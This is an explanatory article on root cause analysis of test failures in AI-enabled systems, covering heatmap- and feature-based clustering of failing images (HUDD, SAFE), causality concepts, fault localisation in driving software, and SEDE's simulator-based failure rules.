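# Root Cause Analysis of Failures in AI-Enabled Systems: Explaining Test Outcomes

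## What it means to find the root cause of a failed test

Root cause analysis means finding out why something failed, in enough detail to prevent it from failing again. Engineers apply it to machines, ordinary software and, more recently, systems with a learned component, such as an image classifier or a steering controller, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than programmer-written rules. They usually start from a failed test and look for the conditions or settings that produced the failure. Much of the research concerns driving, driver monitoring and robotics, where simulators let engineers rerun a failed test with one thing changed.

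### A turned head and a shadow

Suppose a camera on a car's instrument panel films the driver. A neural network classifies the driver's head pose in each image, and other software uses the result to detect drowsiness. The network gets most test images right, but it misjudges the pose when the driver's head is turned beyond a certain angle and a shadow covers part of the face. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) use this combination in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* to illustrate what engineers look for when they inspect failing images. They worked with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes in-car sensing systems.

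A failure is an output or behaviour that violates the ground truth or the system's specification. A network that picks a class, such as "looking top-right", fails when it picks the wrong one. For a network that outputs a number, such as an angle, Fahmy and colleagues count a failure when the error exceeds a threshold that a domain expert sets. A stricter threshold gives the analyst more failures to explain.

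Factors are conditions of the environment or settings of the system that an engineer can name and vary, such as the angle of the head or the angle of the light. A simulator is a program that produces test inputs from chosen factor values. IEE's simulator draws a person seated in a car from values including the pitch, yaw and roll of the head. A scene is the environment and starting state of one simulated test.

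An intervention is a deliberate change to one or more factors, followed by a rerun. The engineer moves the light so that the shadow disappears, leaves the head where it was, and runs the network again. If the answer is now correct, the shadow mattered in this image. The same comparison is much harder with recorded data, because head angle and shadow may change together as a driver turns towards a window. An intervention can change one without the other. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) describes a formal version in which the analyst replaces the equation that normally fixes a variable with a chosen value, so that the change affects only what lies downstream.

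### Why there is often no faulty line to find

When an ordinary program crashes, the developer gets a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at that moment, and can often follow it to the faulty line. A neural network that misreads a head pose does not crash; it performs the same kind of arithmetic as for a right answer and returns a valid class. The code that runs the network may contain no mistake. The network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training and spread over layers of hundreds of neurons. As Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) point out in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, engineers cannot work out the reason for a prediction by inspecting these numbers.

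Whole driving systems have a similar problem, although they contain a lot of hand-written code. One standard debugging technique compares the code that failing tests execute with the code that passing tests execute, and treats the difference as the likely location of the fault. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain that this works poorly for driving systems because most modules run in every scenario, so the record of a failed test covers much of the source code, and because failed tests rarely stop the program where it went wrong.

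### The trigger and the weakness behind it

Suppose a camera system fails in low light because its training set contained too few dark images. Low light is the triggering condition, a part of the environment that changes. The shortage of dark images left a weakness in the model that remains even in bright light, so switching on a lamp stops the failure without fixing the weakness.

Researchers use "root cause" for both the source of a defect and the events that trigger a failure, sometimes within one research group. In their 2020 paper, Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as a source of a defect whose removal reduces or eliminates the defect. Their example is a network that labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set has a severe gender imbalance. The imbalance is the root cause, and engineers might discover it by noticing that the misclassified images show doctors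 with long hair. The 2022 paper instead applies the term to triggering events, such as the turned head and the shadow.

A tool that finds what failing inputs have in common does not automatically find why the system fails on them. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) describes a tool that groups failing images by visual similarity. Two of its groups for head-pose detection contained poses close to the border between two classes, and the researchers traced these failures to a lack of such images in the training set. They had to take that last step themselves because the tool has no mechanism for determining the underlying cause. Failures that look alike can also come from an incomplete definition of the classes, or from a simulator that cannot produce some conditions, and in those cases adding more images of the same sort may not help.

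Knowing the trigger is enough for some purposes. An engineer who knows that the system fails in low light can restrict its use at night, or estimate how often drivers will encounter low light, without knowing anything about the training set. The weakness starts to matter when the engineer wants to repair the model.

### Three questions with one name

Researchers who say that they do root cause analysis may be answering any of these:

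- Under which conditions does the system tend to fail?
- What caused this one failure?
- Which setting or module is at fault?

The question about conditions concerns many tests at once. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) uses "root cause analysis" in this sense, to mean identifying the different scenarios in which a network may fail. An answer might be that the gaze estimate is wrong when the head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the illumination angle is above 45 degrees. Average accuracy can hide such conditions. UnityEyes, a simulator of eye images, produces very few images at the extremes of head rotation, where one eye is barely visible, so a network can score well on its images overall and still be unsafe whenever the driver turns their head that far. Safety standards require engineers to identify such conditions, which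 is one reason so much work on image-processing networks tries to find them.

To explain a single failure, an analyst starts from one event, such as a simulated car hitting a particular obstacle on a particular track, and identifies which parts of that scene contributed to the crash. The explanation need not hold on any other track.

Answering the question about settings and modules requires looking inside the system. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. A car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle, although it had enough room, because the prediction module had forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. That module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the fault was in one filter. The filter was meant to stop the system from expecting nearby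 vehicles to change lanes, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. But its condition was too broad, and it also discarded valid forecasts. Later steps then picked a wrong forecast from those that remained. Knowing that a nearly stationary vehicle ahead triggered the failure would not have led anyone to that filter.

An analysis can also find the faulty code without correctly explaining the failure, as a study at Volvo Autonomous Solutions suggests. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of 12 past incidents with driverless haulage trucks to a group of language-model agents, which proposed ranked explanations. The faulty file appeared among the top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases. Two experts then judged whether any of those three explanations was right. One accepted an explanation in 9 cases, the other in only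 4. In three cases the agents had pointed to the right code, but neither expert accepted their account of why it failed. Twelve incidents from one company's software are too few for firm rates, but the gap between the two experts shows that people who know the system well can disagree about what counts as explaining a failure.

### General and actual causality

Philosophers draw a distinction that separates the first two of these questions. General causality, also called type causality, concerns patterns over many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example "Drowsy driving causes crashes". Analysts use models of this kind to predict, often with probabilities.

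Actual causality, also called token causality, concerns one event that has already happened, as in "The drought caused the famine". It depends on how events actually unfolded, and people mostly judge it afterwards. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* that this is the right framework for explaining a specific, possibly rare failure, for which statistics over past experience are poorly suited.

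Knowing what causes failures in general (general causality) does not establish what caused a particular failure (actual causality), or the reverse. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that a general cause can make no difference in a particular case. For example, shadows may raise the network's error rate across thousands of images, but in one image the head may be turned so far that the network would have failed even in perfect light. An engineer who asks which setting or module is at fault may be asking about either kind of cause, such as which module went wrong in yesterday's crash or which speed limit makes crashes common. Existing frameworks define general causality precisely, but researchers have not yet found a universal mathematical definition of actual causality, according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026). A tool that reports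 "the cause" of one crash therefore relies on one of several definitions.

### How a test produces failures to explain

Before anyone can analyse failures, a testing loop has to collect them. It generates a scene, runs the system in it, checks whether the system failed, stores the scene if it did, and starts again.

To test the driver-monitoring network, the simulator generates an image from a set of factor values and the network classifies it. The correct label follows from those values, so the outcome can be judged without manual labeling. In the gaze-detection work at IEE, for instance, an eye image with a gaze angle between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees automatically receives the label "top center". A person has to label photographs of real drivers, but IEE's engineers still test on them because simulated images are not perfectly faithful.

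A test run of a driving system produces a trajectory instead of a single answer. Elimelech and colleagues use a simulated car that must reach the end of a track without hitting obstacles. A neural controller steers the car using readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The simulator records the car's path, and a function called the status predicate determines whether the car completed its task. A well-trained controller seldom crashes, so testing it on random scenes would be an inefficient way to find failures. Researchers call the deliberate search for scenes that make the system fail "falsification".

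Interventions reuse the same machinery. The analyst removes an obstacle from a stored scene and runs the scene again. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) moves the obstacle instead. The analyst must be able to simulate the controller but does not need access to its internals.

### Why feedback makes diagnosis harder

The simulated car is a closed-loop system, unlike an image classifier, which receives its whole input at once and produces one output. Each steering command changes the car's position, which changes the next lidar measurement and therefore the next command. The modules of a full driving system may run hundreds or thousands of times in this loop during one scenario, and a small early error can grow into a crash much later.

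Elimelech and colleagues show that methods built for classifiers can give wrong explanations of a failed test. If the car crashes early, it has never observed the obstacles at the far end of the track, so they cannot have caused the crash. A method that treats all obstacles alike may still identify them as causes. The researchers keep these obstacles in the analysis, though, because once an intervention prevents the early crash, the car may drive on and encounter them.

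The outcome must also be defined carefully. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after the analyst removes an obstacle, but it hits a different one. If the analyst records only "crash" or "no crash", the removed obstacle will seem irrelevant. Comparing entire trajectories has the opposite problem, because almost any change to the scene alters the path slightly and would therefore count as changing the outcome. The authors instead compare types of failure that the user defines, for example by which obstacle the car hit.

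In systems with several modules, different faults can also look the same from outside. If a car fails to stop behind another, its perception module may have missed the vehicle, or a misconfigured control module may never have sent the braking signal. Shaw and colleagues also warn that repeating a scenario does not always reproduce the result, because simulators and even the operating system's scheduling of tasks can vary from run to run. This undermines the logic of intervention, because if the failure disappears after a change, the change may have had nothing to do with it. The track experiments avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is the only source of variation, which is reasonable for a small simulator but much less so for a full driving stack.

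### Research on debugging lags behind research on testing

A January 2026 mapping study by Shaw and colleagues found little work on what happens after a driving test fails. Their database search returned 6,641 papers from January 2015 to February 2025. They screened the 2,000 that the database ranked as most relevant and kept 15. Two of these catalogue bugs and their fixes, and the other 13 propose or apply a way of debugging. Surveys of testing for driving systems are plentiful, but Shaw and colleagues found that they concentrate on detecting failures and give little attention to analysing them afterwards.

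The study uses the usual division of debugging into localising a fault, explaining how it leads to the failure, and repairing it. It adds a fourth task, simplification, which means reducing a scenario to the smallest set of vehicles, pedestrians or recorded moments in which the failure still occurs. This addition was needed because some papers that claimed to localise faults were in fact looking for triggers in the environment, which fit none of the three usual tasks.

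The count of fifteen is low partly because the study's criteria are narrow. It covers only on-road driving, concentrates on systems built from separate modules, and leaves out general research on explaining neural networks. It also doesn't include the driver-monitoring work described above. Within those limits, the imbalance between testing and debugging still looks real, and Zheng and colleagues independently describe debugging research as disproportionately scarce.

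The study reported that no automated tool could pinpoint the lines of code responsible for a driving failure, but in July 2026 Zheng and colleagues presented HINT, which they describe as the first framework for automated fault localisation at code level in driving systems. For 77.8% of real bugs in Apollo, the faulty class of code was among HINT's top five suggestions (a measure called Class@5). HINT compares what a piece of code does with what it should do according to the design documents. This method suits a badly written filter, but it is much less clear what it could find in a network whose code is correct and whose training data lacked dark images.

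## Grouping failure images by shared cause

Testing an image classifier can produce thousands of failing images. IEE's gaze-detection network, for example, classified 96% of its 132,630 test images correctly but failed on the other 5,371. Few engineers have time to study that many images one by one, and a sample of a few dozen will mostly show the common problems. Clustering algorithms can reduce this work by grouping similar images without needing labels. This approach assumes that images that fail for the same reason resemble each other in some measurable way. Researchers call the resulting groups root cause clusters, although an engineer still has to identify the cause.

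Choosing how to measure similarity between images is the hard part. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because two pictures of the same driver have similar pixels even when the failures have different causes. The two best-developed tools, HUDD and SAFE, use different measures.

### HUDD compares what the network relied on

Fahmy and colleagues introduced HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks), in a 2020 paper. They reasoned that if a DNN fails on two images for the same reason, the same neurons should have influenced both wrong answers.

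HUDD measures this influence with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. The network first processes the image as usual, while the tool records each neuron's activation, meaning its output value. The technique then takes the score of the class that the network picked and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron's relevance flows to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much they contributed:

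Rᵢ = Σₖ (zᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, and Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i in the layer below. In a linear layer, the contribution zᵢₖ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron k, with negative weights counted as zero.

Suppose the lower layer has two neurons, A with activation 2 and B with activation 1. The upper layer also has two, P with relevance 6 and Q with relevance 4. Both connections to P have weight 1, so A contributes 2 and B contributes 1. A therefore gets two thirds of P's relevance, which is 4, and B gets the remaining 2. A's connection to Q is negative and B's is positive, so all of Q's relevance goes to B. A ends up with 4 and B with 6. The total is still 10, and B has more relevance than A even though A was more active.

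The relevance scores for one layer form a matrix called a heatmap. HUDD computes a heatmap for every layer and every failing image, then rescales the scores so that each layer's values run from 0 to 1. It compares two images by the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For two-entry heatmaps of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2), the distance is 0.5. Real heatmaps are much bigger. For example, the heatmap for the eighth layer of AlexNet, the design on which the gaze network is based, has 43,264 entries.

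HUDD then applies hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger keeps the variance within clusters lowest. The result is a tree, which HUDD can cut at different heights to get different numbers of clusters.

To decide where to cut, HUDD calculates the average distance between images within each cluster, weights it by the cluster's share of all the images, and averages the results over the clusters. As the number of clusters grows, this weighted intra-cluster distance drops quickly while large mixed clusters break up, then levels off because further cuts only split small clusters. HUDD uses the number of clusters at the bend in the curve, called the knee point. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest weighted distance, on the assumption that its clusters are the most cohesive.

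The comparison between layers is somewhat crude. The weights already add up to one, but the formula also divides by the number of clusters, so a layer with many clusters scores better even if its clusters are no tighter. Layers with more neurons also tend to produce larger distances because there are more differences to add up.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on four IEE networks and two networks trained on real photographs. It sorted the 5,371 gaze failures into 16 clusters, so an engineer who inspects five images from each looks at only 80. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two classes. Another cluster contained eyes looking at the middle of the picture, a direction for which the network had no class. The network had given these images several wrong labels, so sorting failures by label would have split them up.

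A simulator had generated the driver-monitoring images, so the researchers could check the clusters against its settings. They listed values likely to cause failures, such as gaze angles on a class border or a head turned as far as possible. A cluster counted as having a plausible cause if one of the listed settings varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failures, and its average in the cluster was near a listed value. Of the clusters, 13 of 15 for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose and only 8 of 14 for drowsiness met both conditions. The test was fairly easy to pass for gaze angle, because class borders are 45 degrees apart and anything within 11.25 degrees of a border counted as near, which covers half of all possible angles.

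### SAFE compares what another network sees

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, but companies often buy networks they cannot modify. Even with access, an engineer has to adapt relevance propagation to each type of layer. Also, if only a few neurons matter for a failure, thousands of tiny differences among the others can obscure them.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) proposed SAFE to avoid these problems. Without using the failing network itself, SAFE feeds the failing images to VGG-16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Reusing a network for a new task in this way is a form of transfer learning. SAFE takes 512 numbers, called features, from inside VGG-16 rather than using its classifications. These features describe visual properties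 such as edges and shapes. Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the 512 features to 256 by keeping the directions in which the images vary most.

SAFE clusters these features with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions using two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An image with at least the minimum number of neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other images within the radius of a core point. DBSCAN labels everything else as noise. The clusters can have any shape, and DBSCAN doesn't need their number in advance. SAFE takes the radius from a bend in the curve of nearest-neighbour distances, then tries several minimums and keeps the one that gives the most compact and best-separated clusters. For the head-pose network, with 1,580 failures, it selected a minimum of nine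 and found 20 clusters.

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) report in *SAFE* that their method takes 2.5 to 3.5 minutes to run, while HUDD takes 16 to 65. SAFE's features occupy at most 74 megabytes, compared with 3.5 to 79 gigabytes for HUDD's heatmaps. SAFE's clusters also covered more of the listed trouble values, with medians of 92% for gaze, 64% for drowsiness and 80% for head pose, compared with 71%, 50% and 60% for HUDD. The SAFE figures come from ten runs with retrained networks, but HUDD's come from a single run because it was too slow to repeat.

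HUDD compares images by what the failing network relied on, whereas SAFE compares them by the features that VGG-16 extracts, and VGG-16 had no part in the failure. If the failure was caused by something that VGG-16 barely captures, SAFE cannot group the images by that cause. This may explain why, in the 2022 paper, SAFE put roughly 800 failures of an eyeglasses-detection network into just two clusters in every one of its ten runs, while HUDD found 14. Unless that network has only two ways of failing, two clusters do not narrow down the causes much.

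### Comparing 99 combinations

Both tools extract features, optionally reduce their number, and then cluster the images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* compares 99 combinations of these steps, using 11 kinds of features, three options for reduction and three clustering algorithms. The features include HUDD's heatmaps and those extracted by four ImageNet networks.

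They tested the combinations on six networks. Four process simulated images of car interiors to detect gaze, drowsiness, head pose and children left alone in a car. The other two process real dashboard-camera images to predict steering angles and locate other cars.

To score the clusters, the researchers needed failures whose causes they knew, so they took test images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They covered the face in some images with a hand, a mask, sunglasses or ordinary glasses. They blurred, darkened or added noise to others, or shrank them inside a black border. For the child-detection network, they put an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine, on the back seat. Since the network had been right before the change, the change must have caused the failure. The researchers then mixed the altered images with ordinary failures.

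The clusters were evaluated by purity and coverage. A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that come from one failure scenario, so a cluster of ten images, eight of them blurred, has a purity of 80%. Coverage is the share of scenarios that account for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. The cluster in this example would not cover blur, because only 80% of its images are blurred.

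| Features | Reduction | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | UMAP | DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100.0% |

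ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are also ImageNet networks. The researchers recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, mainly because it copes best with rare causes.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) reduces each image to a point on a flat map. It first builds a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours, using a larger radius where images are sparse and a smaller one where they are crowded. It then moves the points until the links between them on the map match the original graph as closely as possible. Similar images end up in compact groups separated by gaps, which suits DBSCAN. PCA instead preserves overall variation and leaves more overlap between groups. K-means, the main alternative to DBSCAN, assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, so it works best when clusters are round.

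Fine-tuning, or training the ImageNet network further on images from the task, made the grouping much worse. The researchers fine-tuned on images without the injected problems, reasoning that engineers cannot foresee every problem. They suspect the networks lost general features that would have revealed a blur or a strange object.

The researchers think heatmaps did poorly because they record which parts of an image mattered to the network, whereas blur affects the whole image. If one blurred face has a shadow over the mouth and another has a shadow over the eyes, the network may rely on different parts of each, so their heatmaps will differ even though blur caused both failures.

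This explanation also suggests that the benchmark favors ImageNet features. Noise, blur, darkness and shrinking make up 24 of the 29 network-scenario pairings, and all four change the entire picture, which ImageNet features detect well. Heatmaps did much better on failures that the networks already had, such as gaze angles near a class border. HUDD's features with UMAP and DBSCAN reached 92% purity, the highest of any combination, compared with 87% for the recommended pipeline. The recommended pipeline still had higher coverage, 100% compared with 91%, though the researchers had to drop the 90% requirement and infer the causes from simulator settings.

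The size of the gap on the injected failures is also uncertain because the study's figures conflict. The detailed results give HUDD's features with UMAP and DBSCAN an average purity of about 66% on the three driver-monitoring networks, but a later summary of the same experiment gives 99%. The evidence for UMAP with DBSCAN is solid because that pairing does well with many kinds of features, while the evidence against heatmaps is weaker.

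### Rare causes and surplus clusters

In the main experiment every injected cause was equally common, which is rarely true of real test sets, and a rare cause can be the most dangerous one. The researchers therefore built 60 more sets of failures in which the frequencies varied at random. For causes that produced fewer than 18% of the failures in a set, the recommended pipeline's coverage fell from 100% to 85%. With K-means in place of DBSCAN, coverage fell from 87% to 46%. No pipeline did well on causes that produced fewer than 5% of the failures.

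One of SAFE's clusters contained only ten images, all showing an eye in an unusual position. If the minimum number of neighbours had been higher than ten, DBSCAN would have labelled these images as noise and left them out of the results. Engineers concerned with rare hazards should therefore check the images labelled as noise as well as the clusters.

DBSCAN is better than K-means at finding small groups, but it also splits large ones. The recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 injected scenarios it covered, or about six per scenario. K-means with the same features produced 24 clusters and covered 20 scenarios. A safety engineer would probably accept the extra clusters, because reviewing the same problem six times takes some time, whereas a missed problem may stay in the product.

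Surplus clusters matter more when researchers use clusters to count faults. One fault may cause hundreds of failures, so the number of failures is a poor measure of how many different faults the tests have exposed. *CAFD* (2026) estimates the number of faults by clustering VGG-16 features with HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that adapts its radius to each cluster. It cites earlier observations that failures in the same cluster share a root cause and that different clusters have different causes. The second observation does not fit the six clusters per scenario in the 99-pipeline comparison, although the exact pipelines differ.

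Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, also treat each cluster as a distinct fault, and extend the method from images to text and Android apps. They acknowledge that the count's accuracy depends on the clustering, and they examine how well clusters correspond to faults before choosing a pipeline. Such counts may still be useful for ranking one set of tests against another, if the splitting affects both about equally, but they are much less reliable as estimates of how many faults a network has.

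### Images with more than one cause

Clustering can handle a failure that needs two conditions at once, such as the turned head and the shadow, because all the failing images have both features and can form one group. It is less reliable when an image has two separate problems, either of which would be enough to cause the failure. For example, a gaze image might be very dark and also show an eye looking along the border between two classes. HUDD and SAFE put each image in at most one cluster, so this image might be grouped with either the dark images or the borderline ones. An engineer who judges the importance of darkness by the size of its cluster could then underestimate how much it matters.

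Such overlaps occurred in the 99-pipeline comparison, where some images of existing failures fitted several likely causes and others fitted none. The injected failures provide little evidence about this problem, because each came from making a single change to an image that had previously passed.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) takes a more flexible approach to a different kind of system, AI agents that carry out tasks. It groups failures by a written diagnosis covering the cause, trigger and corrective action, rather than by how the failures look. A language model describes each group, and a check confirms that the description fits every member and none of the most similar failures outside the group. A new failure can match several descriptions or none. This handles overlap, but the groups are only as good as the diagnoses, and an engineer with a set of unexplained images does not yet have any.

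### Similar for the wrong reason

Two of HUDD's head-pose clusters consisted of faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the teeth confused the network because they stand out in a grey picture. They may be right, but the clusters contain only failures, so they do not show how often the network succeeded on faces with visible teeth. If it usually succeeded, the teeth are probably not the cause. An engineer could count those successes or, if the simulator allows it, close the mouth and rerun the test.

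SAFE is more prone to this problem because VGG-16's features describe anything visible in the image, relevant or not. HUDD can also have it, because a neuron can be relevant to the network's answer without being the reason the answer is wrong.

*TopoMap* (2025) uses a check that could help distinguish meaningful groups from accidental ones. It clusters test inputs in general, not just failures, and runs them on a normal network and on "mutants", versions with deliberately introduced faults. It then compares how well inputs from selected clusters expose the mutants with how well a random set of the same size does. If the clustered inputs do better, their common features are somehow connected to faults in the network, which visual similarity alone cannot establish.

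### Someone still has to read the clusters

The engineer looks at a handful of images from each cluster, or plays them all as a short animation, and looks for what they have in common. Attaoui and colleagues tested how well 19 PhD students could do this. Each student saw samples of 5, 10 and 15 images from three different clusters. They picked the right common feature 89% of the time with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. With so few participants, the decline may be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that larger samples are more tiring to study and more likely to include an image that does not belong.

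The students' task was easier than an engineer's in one important way, because they chose from a list of possible answers. An engineer has no list and may fail to think of the cause at all. But engineers know their own system, which the students did not. A correct answer only meant naming what the images had in common, and nobody checked whether removing that feature would have prevented the failures.

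The 99-pipeline comparison reports that its recommended pipeline saves 91% of the inspection effort, assuming that viewing a whole cluster as an animation takes no more effort than viewing one image. If the engineer instead views five separate images per cluster, the 174 clusters require up to 870 views for roughly 2,000 altered images, a saving of a little over half. Fahmy and colleagues later automated part of this inspection with SEDE, a tool that turns each cluster into a logical expression over simulator settings.

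## Turning failures into rules about test conditions

A failure rule describes what a group of failures has in common, such as "the head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light angle is above 45 degrees". It is a logical expression over factors, so a program can check any simulated test against it, and a safety engineer can ask how often real drivers will meet those conditions.

### Scoring a rule

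Suppose an engineer tests a head-pose network on eight simulated images. Three factors vary, and each has two values.

| Test | Head turn | Light angle | Glasses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 20° | no | pass |
| 2 | 30° | 20° | yes | pass |
| 3 | 30° | 70° | no | pass |
| 4 | 30° | 70° | yes | fail |
| 5 | 75° | 20° | no | pass |
| 6 | 75° | 20° | yes | pass |
| 7 | 75° | 70° | no | fail |
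| 8 | 75° | 70° | yes | fail |

A rule can go wrong by covering tests that pass or by missing tests that fail. Precision is the share of covered tests that fail, and recall is the share of all failing tests that the rule covers. The rule "head turned more than 60 degrees and light angle above 45 degrees" covers tests 7 and 8. Both fail, so its precision is 2/2, or 100%. It misses test 4, the only other failing test, so its recall is 2/3, or 67%.

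The shorter rule "light angle above 45 degrees" covers tests 3, 4, 7 and 8. Three of the four fail, so its precision is 75%, and it misses no failures, so its recall is 100%. An engineer who wants to keep the system out of dangerous conditions might prefer this rule despite the false alarm on test 3. It is worse for diagnosis because it doesn't show that strong side light causes failures only in combination with something else. Adding a second rule to the longer one, "light angle above 45 degrees and glasses", brings both scores to 100%. Rule learners build such sets automatically, although they seldom reach a perfect score on real data.

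### From real photographs to simulated ones

If the failing images come from a simulator, the engineer can give the settings that produced them to a standard rule learner. Photographs of real drivers have no such settings, so Fahmy and colleagues designed SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs). It takes clusters of failing photographs from HUDD, the heatmap-based tool, and uses the simulator to generate images that would fall into the same clusters. A rule learner can then find rules for each cluster from the settings of the generated images.

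To decide whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster, SEDE runs the image through the network and computes its heatmap. It measures the distance between this heatmap and that of the cluster's medoid, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. It then divides that distance by the cluster's radius, the distance from the medoid to the farthest member. The image belongs to the cluster if the result is 1 or less.

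Random settings would rarely produce such an image, so SEDE uses genetic algorithms. Each candidate is a list of setting values, such as the head angles and the lamp's position. The algorithm maintains a population of 25 candidates, creates new ones by combining existing candidates and changing some of their values, and keeps those that score best on a fitness function. SEDE runs three of these searches for every cluster.

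The opening search uses an algorithm called PaiR, short for Pairwise Replacement. It looks for images that belong to the cluster and differ from each other as much as possible, whether or not the network fails on them. Lower fitness is better:

F(i) = d(i) if d(i) > 1

F(i) = s(i) if d(i) ≤ 1

Here d(i) is the candidate's distance from the medoid divided by the radius, and s(i) is the similarity, at most 1, between its settings and those of its nearest neighbour in the population. Any candidate inside the cluster therefore beats any candidate outside it. Candidates outside compete on how close they are, and candidates inside compete on how different they are. As long as the population still contains an image from outside the cluster, a better newcomer replaces the one farthest away. After that, PaiR compares each newcomer with the existing image most like it and keeps whichever stands further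 apart from the rest. (The paper's printed formula for s would reward similar images, because it uses cosine similarity where the text describes a distance. The reported gains in diversity suggest that the program itself has this right.)

For each of PaiR's images, SEDE then searches for an image with similar settings that belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail. The fitness function sorts candidates into four bands. Candidates outside the cluster score worst, followed by those closer to a different PaiR image. Candidates near the right image that the network still classifies correctly score better, especially if the network is less certain about them. Failing images score best, and their scores improve as they get closer to the PaiR image.

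The last search starts from these failures and finds, for each one, the most similar image that the network gets right. This image may lie outside the cluster, since some clusters may contain no passing images.

### Why the passing images are needed

A genetic search can get stuck. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a search that produces only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the network. If the learner received only these failures, "blue eyes" would describe them as well as the head angle does.

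The search for passing images changes each failing image as little as possible until the network succeeds. In this example, it might find a blue-eyed person whose head is turned slightly less. Blue eyes then occur in both passing and failing images, so they no longer help to predict failure, while head angle still does. Close pairs also help to locate the threshold. If the network fails at 52 degrees and succeeds at 49, the threshold probably lies between them, whereas a passing image at 10 degrees would leave a wide gap.

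The comparison can still mislead, because the nearest passing image may differ from the failure in several settings at once, such as a slightly smaller head turn and a slightly higher lamp, and the learner cannot determine which change mattered. PaiR reduces this risk by requiring variety, since an accidental similarity is less likely to hold across 25 deliberately different images.

### Learning the rule with PART

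PART, the rule learner in SEDE, builds its rules from decision trees. A decision tree splits examples by one factor at a time, such as whether the head is turned more than 50 degrees, until each final group, called a leaf, contains mostly passes or mostly failures. PART builds part of such a tree, turns the leaf with the most images into a rule, then discards the tree and removes the images that the rule covers. It repeats this with the remaining images until none are left.

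The result is a list that the engineer reads from the top, stopping at the first line that applies. Fahmy and colleagues give this example for head pose:

1. Head turned more than 50.34 degrees to the driver's left: fail
2. Head turned less than 13.34 degrees to the left, or turned right: pass
3. Head tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30 degrees to the left: fail
4. Head tilted 60 degrees or less: pass
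5. Anything else: fail

SEDE turns the list into one expression by combining each "fail" line with the negation of every line above it. The printed expression is long, but it simplifies to two cases. The network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees to the left, or if it is turned at least 13.34 degrees to the left and also tilted more than 60 degrees. The decimals come from the particular images the search happened to produce, so an engineer should read 50.34 as "about 50".

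PART leaves out any factor that does not help separate the failures from the passes. It can therefore miss a condition that the failures depend on, because the passing images are deliberately similar to the failing ones. If the network fails only when the driver looks up, the drivers in the nearby passing images will probably be looking up too, and PART will omit that condition. For every factor that PART omitted, SEDE adds the range from the lowest to the highest value among the failing images. In the example, this adds the condition that the head points up by more than 10 degrees.

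The added ranges bring back some of the problem that the passing images were meant to solve. If all the failing images happened to show blue eyes, this step would put blue eyes back in the rule. Engineers would benefit from keeping the two parts of the expression separate, because the conditions from PART distinguish failures from similar passes, while the added ranges only describe the values found in the failing images.

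### How often the networks fail inside the rules

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three IEE networks. Two classify head pose, and the third locates 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. The third network and one of the head-pose networks use a simulator called IEE-Faces, which has 13 settings and takes 20 seconds to draw an image. The other head-pose network uses IEE-Humans, a more detailed simulator that has 23 settings and takes 100 seconds per image.

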